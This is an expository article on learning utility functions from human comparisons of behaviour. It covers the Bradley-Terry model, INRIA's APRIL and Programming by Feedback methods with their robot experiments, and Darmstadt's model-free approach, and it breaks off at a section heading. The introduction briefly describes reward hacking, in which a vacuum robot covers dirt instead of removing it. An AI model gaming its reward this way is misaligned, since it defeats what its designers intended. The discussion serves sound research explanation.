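# Linear utility functions and neural reward models: two ways of learning a score from comparisons of behaviour

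## What does it mean to learn a score from comparisons of behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons to teach a robot or computer program how to behave. A person looks at two examples of its behaviour and says which is better, and an algorithm works out from many such answers what the person wants. In the most common version, the algorithm fits a function that gives every piece of behaviour a score, then searches for behaviour with a high score. Groups in France and Germany published the first methods of this kind in 2011. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind combined the idea with deep neural networks, and AI companies later applied it to language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and describes it as now one stage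 in a longer training process.

### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Lambert's first example is a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, and the two possible actions are turning the heater on or off. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A policy may also be random, giving each action a probability. A trajectory is one complete run, from the first state to the last, usually written as a list of its states and actions in order: $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$. A segment is a short clip of a trajectory.

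Ordinarily the designer also writes a reward function, which pays the agent a number after each action. The thermostat earns 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 1$ every step counts equally. Chance usually plays some part, so one policy can produce many different trajectories, and the agent looks for the policy whose return is highest on average.

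The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but rewards for most tasks are harder to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four difficulties in designing rewards. One is reward hacking, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner is rewarded once all the dirt is gone, but it detects dirt only through a camera, so it can earn the same reward by covering the dirt as by removing it. The reward the designer wrote doesn't match what they intended, and a thorough search for high return can find behaviour that exploits the difference.

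Even a designer who foresees such traps has to choose numbers, and some numbers have no good basis. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, point to a study of medical treatment in which the reward for a patient's death was −60. With any finite value, a large enough benefit elsewhere in the sum can make up for a death, which presumably nobody intends.

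Inverse reinforcement learning gets around this problem by inferring the reward from a person's demonstration of the task. It needs somebody who can perform the task, and often there is no such person. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where the goal concerns the swarm as a whole and an expert can neither write down a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. The expert can often still watch two attempts and say which was better.

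### Comparisons in place of a reward

Wirth and colleagues replace the reward in the standard decision process with a probability, $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, that the person will prefer trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$. They keep the set of states, the set of actions, the probability of each starting state, the rule giving the chance of each next state, and the discount factor. The preference is a probability because people make mistakes and might answer differently if asked about the same pair again. The agent never observes $\rho$. It sees only a list of answers of the form "$\tau_1$ was better than $\tau_2$", and from these it has to find a policy that fits the person's preferences as well as possible.

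The learning usually happens in a loop. The agent produces trajectories, the person compares a pair of them, and the algorithm revises its estimate of what the person wants and computes a new policy. That policy then produces the trajectories for the next comparison. Some methods instead learn in a single pass from the comparisons available at the start.

A person can compare whole trajectories, two actions in the same state, or two states. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the last two with chess, where commentators have long marked moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and marked positions according to which side stands better. These marks rank moves and positions, but nobody could work out from them how many games a player would go on to win. Judging a single action is hard because the person has to foresee where it leads. Wirth and colleagues argue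 that whole trajectories are the easiest to compare, since the person can see how each one turned out.

A comparison shows which of two trajectories is better, but not which steps made it better. Working out how much each step contributed is the temporal credit assignment problem, and the algorithm has to rely on an assumption to solve it. A common one is that the score of a trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps, just as a return is a sum of rewards.

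### From answers to a score

Wirth and colleagues sort the methods by what the algorithm learns from the answers. Some methods learn a policy directly. For example, Wilson and colleagues' 2012 method kept a probability distribution over possible policies and shifted it towards policies whose trajectories lay close to the preferred ones. Other methods learn a preference relation model, which predicts whether one option is preferred to another without scoring either. The rest learn a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each trajectory and gives the preferred trajectory the higher number.

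Once the algorithm has fitted a utility function, the function can rate trajectories that nobody has compared. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use it in place of the missing reward for thousands of trials, without the person having to rate them. However, every error in the fitted function carries over into the policy.

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum. It requires a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers describing a state, an action or a whole trajectory. For a state, Akrour and colleagues mention the agent's current speed and whether it has bumped into a pedestrian; a trajectory's features are often the sums of such numbers over its steps. If $\psi(\tau)$ is the feature vector of a trajectory and $\theta$ a list of weights of the same length, then

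$$U(\tau) = \theta^\top \psi(\tau) = \theta_1 \psi_1(\tau) + \theta_2 \psi_2(\tau) + \ldots$$

The designer chooses the features and the algorithm learns the weights.

Suppose two features describe a run of the cleaning robot: the number of square metres it cleaned and the number of times it hit the furniture. In run A the robot cleaned 6 square metres and hit nothing. In run B it cleaned 10 square metres and hit the furniture four times. The owner prefers A. With $\theta_1$ as the weight on area and $\theta_2$ as the weight on collisions, $6\theta_1$ must exceed $10\theta_1 + 4\theta_2$, which simplifies to $\theta_2 < -\theta_1$. So if cleaning counts in the robot's favour, a collision lowers the score by more than one square metre raises it. In run C the robot cleaned 9 square metres and hit the furniture once, and the owner prefers this run to A. Then $9\theta_1 + \theta_2$ must exceed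 $6\theta_1$, so $\theta_2 > -3\theta_1$, and a collision lowers the score by less than three square metres raise it. The two comparisons together place the penalty for a collision between the value of one square metre and the value of three, without the owner having to give a number.

Strict inequalities of this kind fail as soon as the owner gives an answer that contradicts an earlier one. Many methods therefore treat each answer as a matter of probability, and the prevalent choice, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each item has a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a trajectory is $e^{U(\tau)}$, this becomes

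$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{U(\tau_1)}}{e^{U(\tau_1)} + e^{U(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(\tau_1) - U(\tau_2))}}.$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in scores. For the cleaning robot, weights of 0.5 per square metre and −1 per collision agree with both of the owner's answers. With these weights, run A scores 3 and run B scores 1. The difference is 2, so the model gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2}) = 1/1.135$, or about 0.88, that the owner would choose A over B. Run C scores 3.5, half a point more than A, so the probability that the owner prefers C to A is about 0.62. When two runs have equal scores, the probability is 0.5.

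The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 103 and 101 would give the same 0.88. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. To learn the utility function, the algorithm adjusts the function's parameters to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. A contradictory answer shifts the parameters somewhat but doesn't make the problem insoluble. Instead of a weighted sum, $U$ can also be a neural network that produces a score, which the RLHF literature calls a reward model.

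### Who worked where

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups arrived at the idea independently in 2011. One was in the Paris region, where Riad Akrour was writing a doctorate under Michèle Sebag and Marc Schoenauer at the French research institute INRIA and the Université Paris-Sud. The other was in Germany, where Eyke Hüllermeier at Marburg and Johannes Fürnkranz at the Technical University of Darmstadt were working on preference learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with rankings and comparisons. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, the German collaboration's first paper, as a first step towards joining preference learning to reinforcement learning. Christian Wirth and Gerhard Neumann later developed the work with Fürnkranz at Darmstadt.

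The French and German lines soon partly merged. Akrour finished his doctorate in 2014 and then spent more than six years at Darmstadt, according to Akrour (2024), *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*. While there, he co-wrote the 2017 survey with Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann. Neumann had by then moved to the University of Lincoln. In 2014, Hüllermeier returned to Paderborn, where he had taken his doctorate, according to Paderborn University's page *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*. He has since moved to LMU Munich, and he co-wrote the 2023 survey of RLHF, which describes itself as the continuation of the 2017 survey.

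When they wrote their 2017 paper, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two of Akrour's papers, from 2012 and 2014. They describe their own contribution as scale, since they applied the approach to video games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts, while the earlier experiments had used small problems. The name RLHF came later. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that people now cite the 2017 paper as a founding work of RLHF, although it used the older term, preference-based reinforcement learning.

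### Why "utility" and not "reward"

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function is part of the problem and stays fixed, but a function fitted to comparisons changes whenever new comparisons arrive. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann at Darmstadt call the learned function a utility function instead of a reward, because it is "subject to drift". They add that they do not use the word "utility" to model attitudes to risk. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz from 2013, credits the point about drift to Akrour and his co-authors in Paris.

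The cleaning robot example shows how this drift happens. After the owner's first answer, weights of 1 per square metre and −5 per collision fit the evidence, giving run A a score of 6 and run C a score of 4. The second answer rules out those weights. Changing them to 1 and −2 leaves A's score at 6 but raises C's to 7. Only the evidence has changed, not the owner's taste or run C. Christiano and colleagues describe the same drift in the score they call a reward. They warn that their learned reward may be "non-stationary", and they chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward.

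The other reason concerns how much the fitted function has to get right. A person may judge by a standard that no reward on single steps can express. An owner might not mind the robot crossing the rug once but object to a second crossing. If the robot's state does not record the first crossing, a reward based only on the present state and action must be the same for both. Wirth and colleagues conclude that the person's true reward may be impossible to reconstruct, and that it is enough to find a function that leads to the same best policy. Many functions can do that. For instance, doubling both of the cleaning robot's weights doubles every score but does not change the best policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that RLHF relies on the same assumption, though it is usually left unstated. Matching the best policy is a weaker requirement than being accurate everywhere, but it is still hard to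 check because nobody has written down the person's own standard.

Both the older and the newer methods start with people's comparisons of behaviour and fit a function meant to explain them. In the older methods that function is usually a weighted sum of chosen features, and since 2017 it has usually been a neural network. How much of the mathematics applies to both? How do their differences affect the number of comparisons people have to make, the meaning of the resulting scores, the choice of pairs to show, and the behaviour of a system trained hard to raise its score?

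## How did the INRIA group learn a linear utility from rankings of robot demonstrations?

The INRIA group developed its method for swarms of small and possibly unreliable robots, where an expert can rank a robot's attempts at a task but can't write a reward for the task or demonstrate it. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) liken programming such a robot to working out how a single ant should behave so that the colony does its job. Simulation helps little because the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and real robots differ slightly from one another when they leave the factory.

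The group published three versions of its method, all of which assume a linear utility, $U(\tau) = \theta^\top \psi(\tau)$. The basic method appeared in 2011. In 2012 the group added a better way of choosing what to show the expert, and in 2014 it replaced the single estimate of the weights $\theta$ with a probability distribution.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy for a fixed number of time steps. The expert compares the demonstration with earlier ones. An algorithm refits the weights $\theta$ to all the rankings collected so far. The robot then tries out new policies without the expert, scores each with the refitted utility, and selects the next policy to demonstrate. In the 2011 version, the expert placed each new demonstration in a ranking of all the earlier ones. From 2012, the expert only said whether the new demonstration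 was better or worse than the best so far, which is one bit of information per round.

Most of the robot's trials took place between demonstrations to the expert. In the 2011 robot experiments, a policy was a small neural network that turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. The network had 121 adjustable parameters. An evolutionary algorithm changed these parameters at random, ran the robot with each changed network and kept the best one. In one experiment, this search tried 70 networks for every one the expert saw.

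### Why the utility scores behaviour and not policy parameters

Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility to a description of the robot's behaviour, because the expert judges only what the robot did. Learning a utility from the network's parameters, which the search changes, would be simpler and would let the robot score a new network without running it. But a tiny change in one parameter can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes everything it does afterwards. Two nearly identical networks can therefore behave so differently that one should score high and the other low.

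In a simulated maze, the group also tested the alternative, a utility fitted to the 121 parameters. It learned very little, and the robot needed about as many demonstrations as it did without a learned utility.

A drawback of scoring behaviour is that nobody knows how to compute a network that would produce the behaviour the utility rates highly. The robot has to run each candidate network to find out how it behaves.

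### Features from sensor and motor readings

Earlier work on learning rewards from demonstrations used features, such as how often a car leaves the road, that were chosen by someone who understood the task. The swarm robots lacked the information needed to compute such features. For example, a robot can't compute its distance from a target without its location. The group therefore built the features from the robot's log, which records the sensor readings and motor commands at every time step.

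A clustering algorithm reads the log and keeps a list of typical readings, called sensorimotor states. It compares each new reading with every entry on the list. If the reading differs from all of them by more than a set tolerance $\varepsilon$, it goes on the list as a new state. The features of a trajectory are the shares of time the robot spent in each state:

$$\psi_i(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of time steps with a reading within } \varepsilon \text{ of state } i}{\text{total number of time steps}}.$$

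For example, if the robot spent 30% of a demonstration driving straight ahead with a wall close on its left, the feature for that combination of readings is 0.3. The list grows as the robot enters new states. Earlier demonstrations get a zero for each new state because the robot was never in it.

A weight on one of these features works like a reward for each time step spent in the corresponding state. The expert ranks only whole demonstrations, but the fitted weights give a value to each state. This description of behaviour is crude because it leaves out the order of events and treats two places as the same state if the sensors give the same readings there. The infrared sensors in the 2011 experiments had a range of 6 centimetres, so all places far from a wall looked alike. A smaller $\varepsilon$ distinguishes states more finely but increases their number exponentially, which Akrour and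 colleagues call the main limitation of their approach. With the value they chose, there were fewer than 1,000 features.

### Fitting the weights with a ranking SVM

To find the weights, the 2011 and 2012 papers use a ranking SVM, a version of the support vector machine adapted to rankings. Let $\tau_i^+$ be the winner of comparison $i$ and $\tau_i^-$ the loser. The algorithm solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i$$

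subject to

$$\theta^\top \psi(\tau_i^+) - \theta^\top \psi(\tau_i^-) \;\ge\; 1 - \xi_i \quad\text{and}\quad \xi_i \ge 0 \quad\text{for every comparison } i.$$

When the $\xi_i$ are zero, the constraint requires each winner to outscore the loser by a margin of at least one point. Without this margin, setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the constraints, since every comparison would be a tie. The choice of one point is arbitrary, because multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies every gap by ten. Since larger weights can widen the gaps in this way, the algorithm looks for the smallest weights that still achieve the margin. This is equivalent to fixing the overall size of the weights and making the narrowest gap between a winner and a loser as wide as possible.

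For example, the owner of the cleaning robot in the previous section preferred run A (6 square metres, no collisions) to run B (10 square metres, four collisions), and run C (9 square metres, one collision) to run A. These preferences are consistent with any collision penalty between one and three square metres. The ranking SVM selects a penalty of 1.4 square metres, with weights of 0.625 per square metre and −0.875 per collision. The scores are then 2.75 for B, 3.75 for A and 4.75 for C, exactly one point apart.

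The slack variables $\xi_i$ let the algorithm find a solution even when no weights satisfy every answer. This happens, for example, if the owner later says that B was better than A, contradicting the earlier answer. The algorithm can then let one or both of the gaps fall short, with a penalty of $C$ for each point of shortfall. A large $C$ favours weights that come closer to satisfying every answer. The group used $C = 1$ in 2011 and $C = 100$ in 2012.

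### The 2011 experiments

The fitted utility gives a weight of zero to any sensorimotor state that appears in no earlier demonstration, so reaching a new state never raises a policy's score. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a novelty bonus, which depended on how much the states visited by a candidate policy differed from those in the most similar earlier demonstration. They gave the bonus more weight after a successful demonstration and less after a run of failures.

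The group tested the method in a robot simulator, where a program that was given the goal made every comparison in place of a person. In the maze, the robot had to reach a zone at the far end, and the program ranked a run higher if it came closer to the zone or arrived sooner. The robot reached the zone after an average of 39 demonstrations over 41 repetitions. The same evolutionary search took 140 when it had no learned utility and the program had to judge the candidates directly. The learned utility reduced the number of demonstrations because the search could use it to discard unpromising networks before the program had to judge them.

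In another test, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned utility cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten. In a 4 × 4 grid world, however, the full method took about 30 demonstrations to find a perfect policy, while a search that ignored the goal and looked only for novel behaviour took about 20. The grid was small enough for variety alone to succeed. In the maze, the novelty search did worse than both of the other methods.

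### Choosing the next demonstration: expected utility of selection

The novelty bonus was a rule of thumb that rewarded unfamiliar behaviour whether or not the expert was likely to care about it. The 2012 method, APRIL, instead derives the value of a demonstration from the uncertainty about the weights. A dozen or so answers can't determine the weights of hundreds of features, so many weight vectors fit the answers equally well. The set of all such vectors is called the version space, and the ranking SVM returns only one of them.

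Suppose the best demonstration so far is $\tau^*$ and the robot is considering $\tau$ as the next one. The expert will compare the two, and the robot will keep the winner. If the expert's true weights are $\theta$, the utility of the winner is the larger of $\theta^\top\psi(\tau)$ and $\theta^\top\psi(\tau^*)$. The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm averages over the version space $W$:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \in W}\left[\max\left(\theta^\top\psi(\tau),\; \theta^\top\psi(\tau^*)\right)\right].$$

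This is the expected utility of selection. The new demonstration divides the version space into $W^+$, the weight vectors under which $\tau$ wins, and $W^-$, those under which $\tau^*$ remains the best. The average then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(\tau) = P(W^+)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\theta^\top\psi(\tau) \mid W^+\right] + P(W^-)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\theta^\top\psi(\tau^*) \mid W^-\right].$$

In the cleaning example, suppose each square metre adds 1 point and each collision subtracts $p$ points, with every value of $p$ between 1 and 3 equally likely. Run C is the best so far and scores $9 - p$, which is 7 on average. The robot could next demonstrate run D, with 11 square metres and two collisions, or run E, with 9.2 square metres and one collision. Run D scores $11 - 2p$, also 7 on average, while run E averages 7.2. A robot that always showed the run with the highest average score would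 choose E. But E is certain to beat C, so the robot would learn nothing from the owner's answer, and the expected utility of selection is 7.2. Run D beats C only if $p$ is less than 2. D averages 8 in that half of the range, and in the other half the robot keeps C, which averages 6.5. The expected utility of selection for D is therefore 7.25, so the robot should show D.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, developed this criterion for recommender systems, which show a user several products and ask for a favourite. In principle, a better measure of a question's value is the expected posterior utility. This is the value the robot expects to reach if, after the answer, it searches for the best behaviour under its revised estimate instead of choosing between the two demonstrations. Computing it for one pair requires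 a separate search for each of the two possible answers. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, under very general assumptions, the best question by this measure is also the best set of recommendations, so an algorithm can look for the set with the highest expected utility of selection and skip the extra searches. Akrour gives the intuition that a good set of recommendations is varied, and that variety also makes a question informative.

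The result applies when the algorithm may choose both items. APRIL always uses the best demonstration so far as one of them. This halves what the expert has to watch, but APRIL may miss the best pair. In *Interactive Robot Education*, a 2013 workshop paper, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag argue that the loss from fixing one item should be modest. If the expert makes no mistakes and the fixed item has the highest expected utility, the best pair that includes it achieves at least 75% of the highest possible expected posterior utility.

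### Why APRIL approximates the criterion

Even the faster criterion took too much computation for a robot. It requires an average over a continuous space with one dimension per feature, and the algorithm has to repeat the calculation for every candidate policy. Akrour and colleagues therefore replaced each average with a single weight vector. Solving the ranking SVM with the added constraint "$\tau$ beats $\tau^*$" gives a vector $\theta_+$ to represent $W^+$. Adding the opposite constraint instead gives $\theta_-$ to represent $W^-$.

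The two regions also need probabilities. Here the algorithm uses the value $F$ that the ranking SVM's objective reaches at its solution. A high $F$ means that the answers are hard to reconcile with the added constraint, which suggests that few weight vectors satisfy it, so $1/F$ stands in for the probability. The approximate criterion is

$$\mathrm{AEUS}(\tau) = \frac{1}{F(\theta_+)}\,\theta_+^\top\psi(\tau) + \frac{1}{F(\theta_-)}\,\theta_-^\top\psi(\tau^*),$$

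averaged over several trajectories of the same policy. The two fractions need not add up to one, so they are only a rough substitute for probabilities, and the approximation loses the guarantees of the original criterion.

To check how much this matters, Akrour and colleagues drew a hidden weight vector at random and had the algorithm search for the best of 1,000 random points by comparing pairs. With 10 to 100 dimensions, the shortcut did nearly as well as a much slower estimate based on 10,000 sampled weight vectors. But its advantage over choosing points at random shrank as the number of dimensions grew, and real robot logs could produce hundreds of features.

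### Mountain car and cancer treatment

The main APRIL experiments used two standard test problems, again with synthetic feedback. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth. A program chose the run that reached the top soonest or, if none did within 1,000 time steps, the one that came closest. In the cancer problem, the policy sets a monthly drug dose for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the program chose the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity.

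The group compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration of the task, and averaged the results over 101 runs. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy in its second round on the cancer problem and after seven rounds on average in mountain car. APRIL caught up after about 15 rankings on both problems. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary search, did not catch up within the rounds tested. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a couple of dozen one-bit answers can be enough to learn a competent policy.

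That is very little information compared with a complete expert demonstration, and the policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 parameters. But the "expert" in the cancer experiment was a fixed formula that never gave an inconsistent answer. The experiment therefore shows that APRIL can recover an objective somebody has already written down, but not that it can learn a doctor's judgement.

### From one weight vector to a posterior

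Human experts were less reliable. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report that trials of APRIL on a real robot showed the need to account for mistaken answers. One wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights from the version space. The ranking SVM tolerates contradictions through its slack variables, but it returns only one weight vector, with no measure of uncertainty.

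Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, therefore keep a posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weight vectors. Since only the relative sizes of the weights matter, they consider vectors of length one. Before the first answer, every direction is equally likely. Each answer then multiplies the probability of a weight vector by the chance that an expert with those weights would have given that answer:

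$$p(\theta \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \prod_i P\left(\tau_i^+ \succ \tau_i^- \mid \theta\right).$$

The chance of a wrong answer depends on the utility difference and falls to zero once the difference is large enough. In the cleaning example, the owner's second answer would make a collision penalty slightly above three square metres less likely but would not rule it out, and later answers could make it more likely again.

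The linear utility makes the posterior easy to use. The expected score of a trajectory is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^\top\psi(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^\top\psi(\tau),$$

so the algorithm can average the weight vectors once and score any behaviour with the result. The expected utility of selection doesn't simplify in this way, because it contains a maximum. Akrour and colleagues optimise it through a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems:

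1. Draw one weight vector from the posterior and find the best policy for it.
2. Take the part of the posterior under which this policy's average behaviour beats the best demonstration so far, and average the weight vectors in that part.
3. Find the best policy for this average vector, and repeat from step 2 until the expected utility of selection stops rising.

Each repetition either raises the expected utility of selection or leaves it unchanged. Under the utility functions for which the old candidate beat the best demonstration, the new candidate does at least as well on average, and under the others the robot can still use its best demonstration. The procedure may stop at a local optimum, so the group ran it from ten different starting vectors and kept the best result. The algorithm does not account for mistaken answers when choosing demonstrations, but this lowers expected utility by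 at most a small, bounded amount.

### Experiments with people and with programs

In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour and colleagues describe a test in which they served as the experts themselves. They trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to approach another robot whose lights were on. This was a simplified version of docking, which swarm robots need to join into a larger machine. This time the features were 16 states that the researchers defined by hand, rather than clusters of readings. Fifteen represented combinations of distance and direction, and one represented having no target in sight. After each 80-step demonstration, the expert activated the robot's front sensors to signal "better" or its back sensors to signal "worse".

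In all five runs the robot reached its goal after five answers. In one run the expert's third answer was a mistake, and the weight on having no target in sight became the largest. The robot recovered one answer later. This is direct evidence that the method works with people who make mistakes, although the task was easy and the experts had designed the algorithm.

The 2014 paper reports four experiments:

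| Task | Comparisons needed | Runs averaged | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: reach a target among 25 cells | 30 | 21 | Program |
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 | 48 | Program |
| Bicycle: ride without falling over | 15 | 21 | Program |
| Nao: bring a humanoid robot into a target position | 10 with 13 states, 24 with 20 states | 5 | Not stated |

One target for the 58-centimetre-tall Nao was a raised hand. *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) gives slightly higher figures for the Nao, 12 and 25 comparisons. People probably judged the Nao's behaviour, since Akrour and colleagues' poster for *Programming by Feedback* describes the robot's training as "in-situ" and says that all the experts, including the researchers, made mistakes.

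The simulated answers included deliberate errors, which made these tests harder than APRIL's. The method still needed fewer comparisons than Wilson and colleagues' 2012 method, which learned a distribution over policies. That method needed about 15 comparisons for the cartpole and 20 for the bicycle. Akrour and colleagues attribute the improvement on the bicycle to learning a utility over behaviour, which left about a fifth as many parameters to estimate.

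The number of comparisons needed depended heavily on the features. The cartpole had only nine, each measuring how much time the pole spent near a particular combination of angle and speed. One of these combinations was close to perfect balance, so the algorithm mainly had to learn to give that feature the highest weight. In the grid world, each of the 25 cells had its own feature, so learning that one cell was good revealed nothing about the cell beside it. The group attributes the slow progress there to this representation.

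These small numbers cover only the questions put to the expert. The algorithm also needed to predict the effects of the robot's actions to work out which policy would score well. For the Nao and the grid world, the group estimated these effects from 1,000 randomly sampled transitions, each recording a state, an action and the state that followed. The group used 33,000 transitions for the cartpole and an existing simulator for the bicycle.

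## How did the Darmstadt method learn without a model of the environment?

In 2016, Wirth and colleagues at Darmstadt published a method that, unlike INRIA's, doesn't have to predict the effects of the agent's actions. In reinforcement learning, a model is a rule that gives the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. A model-free method learns only from what happened when the agent acted, without being given this rule or estimating it.

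In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues give several reasons for learning without a model of the environment. A real machine's behaviour depends on many unknown factors, so nobody can write down a rule that predicts it. Estimating such a rule can take a lot of data, especially when states and actions vary continuously. A planning algorithm may exploit small errors in the estimated model and produce behaviour that fails on the real machine.

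The Darmstadt method has a training loop much like INRIA's, and its utility is again a weighted sum of features. It differs in how it fits the weights, improves the policy and chooses what to show the expert.

### Constraints on pairs of trajectories

The way of fitting the weights comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of the state's features, $r(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The average return of a policy $\pi$ is then $\theta^\top \psi(\pi)$, where

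$$\psi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

is the discounted sum of features that the policy produces on average. The expert's policy $\pi^*$ should earn a higher return than any alternative $\pi_i$, so the weights have to satisfy $\theta^\top\psi(\pi^*) > \theta^\top\psi(\pi_i)$.

Computing $\psi(\pi)$ means averaging over every trajectory the policy could produce, which takes a model or many runs. Wirth and colleagues replace the policies in these constraints with single trajectories. For one trajectory, the algorithm only has to add up the features of the states the agent visited:

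$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t).$$

Each answer then requires the utility difference between the winner $\tau_i^+$ and the loser $\tau_i^-$ to be positive:

$$d_i(\theta) = \theta^\top\left(\psi(\tau_i^+) - \psi(\tau_i^-)\right) > 0.$$

Neither trajectory has to be any good, since both are the agent's own attempts.

As in INRIA's method, the same weights give each state a utility, $U(s) = \theta^\top\phi(s)$, which the algorithm can use as a reward. The utility doesn't include actions, so wasted effort lowers the score only if the states reflect it.

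### A linear utility with curved features

A weighted sum of raw measurements is too simple for many control tasks. In the swing-up task, for example, the agent has to swing a hanging pendulum up and keep it upright. If the only feature is the pendulum's angle, from −180° to 180° with 0° upright, a weighted sum either rises or falls across the whole range, so it can't be highest when the pendulum is upright.

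Wirth and colleagues therefore use radial basis functions as features. Each one measures how close the current state is to a fixed point $c_j$, called its centre:

$$\phi_j(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s - c_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The feature equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width $h$. A positive weight on a feature centred at 0° creates a peak in the utility where the pendulum is upright, and a negative weight creates a dip there. With hundreds of centres, the utility can have peaks and dips across the range of possible states. The utility is still linear in the weights, so every answer gives a linear constraint.

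The algorithm centres its features on states the agent has visited, which puts them where they are needed. In a grid world, each cell gets its own feature, so a weighted sum can represent any assignment of values to cells exactly.

This saves the designer from inventing features for each task, but it leaves many weights to learn. The swing-up task had 700 features, and the expert gave at most 41 answers. The result depends heavily on how the algorithm chooses among the many weight vectors that fit those answers. Wirth and colleagues tested two estimators.

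### The Bayesian estimator

One way to choose the weights is to minimise the 0–1 loss, which is the number of answers they violate (comparisons with $d_i(\theta) \le 0$). However, many weight vectors can achieve the same loss, and some of them put the winners ahead by a negligible amount.

The Bayesian estimator combines the count with a preference for larger differences. Before any answers arrive, each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. After $N$ answers, the likelihood of a weight vector is

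$$P(\text{answers} \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathbb{1}\left(d_i(\theta) > 0\right) + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m\, d_i(\theta)}}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the weights agree with the answer and 0 if they don't. The other term is a logistic function of the utility difference, and $m$ sets its steepness.

With ten answers, each answer that the weights satisfy contributes a factor between 0.95 and 1, and each one they violate contributes at most 0.05. Weights that barely satisfy all ten have a likelihood of about 0.60, while weights that violate one have a likelihood of at most 0.05, however large the other differences are. Satisfying another answer therefore always raises the likelihood more than increasing the differences does, as Wirth and colleagues intended.

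The drawback is that the formula penalizes mistakes more heavily as answers accumulate. With 25 answers, a violated answer contributes at most 0.02. Someone who gets one answer in ten wrong would give more wrong answers over time, while the formula treated each one as less and less likely. Wirth's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), revises the method, dropping the indicator and keeping only the logistic term.

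No simple formula gives the posterior, so the algorithm draws samples from it by elliptical slice sampling, a technique for problems with a normal prior. The sampler starts with a current weight vector, draws a second vector from the prior, and forms an ellipse that passes through both. It sets a random threshold below the current vector's likelihood, then tries random points on the ellipse, narrowing the search toward the current vector after each failure. The first point with a likelihood above the threshold becomes the next sample. Over many repetitions, the samples fall in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Wirth and colleagues discarded the first 100,000 samples and kept the next 100,000.

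From these samples, the algorithm took either the most likely weight vector or the average of them all. Wirth and colleagues tested both.

### The linear program

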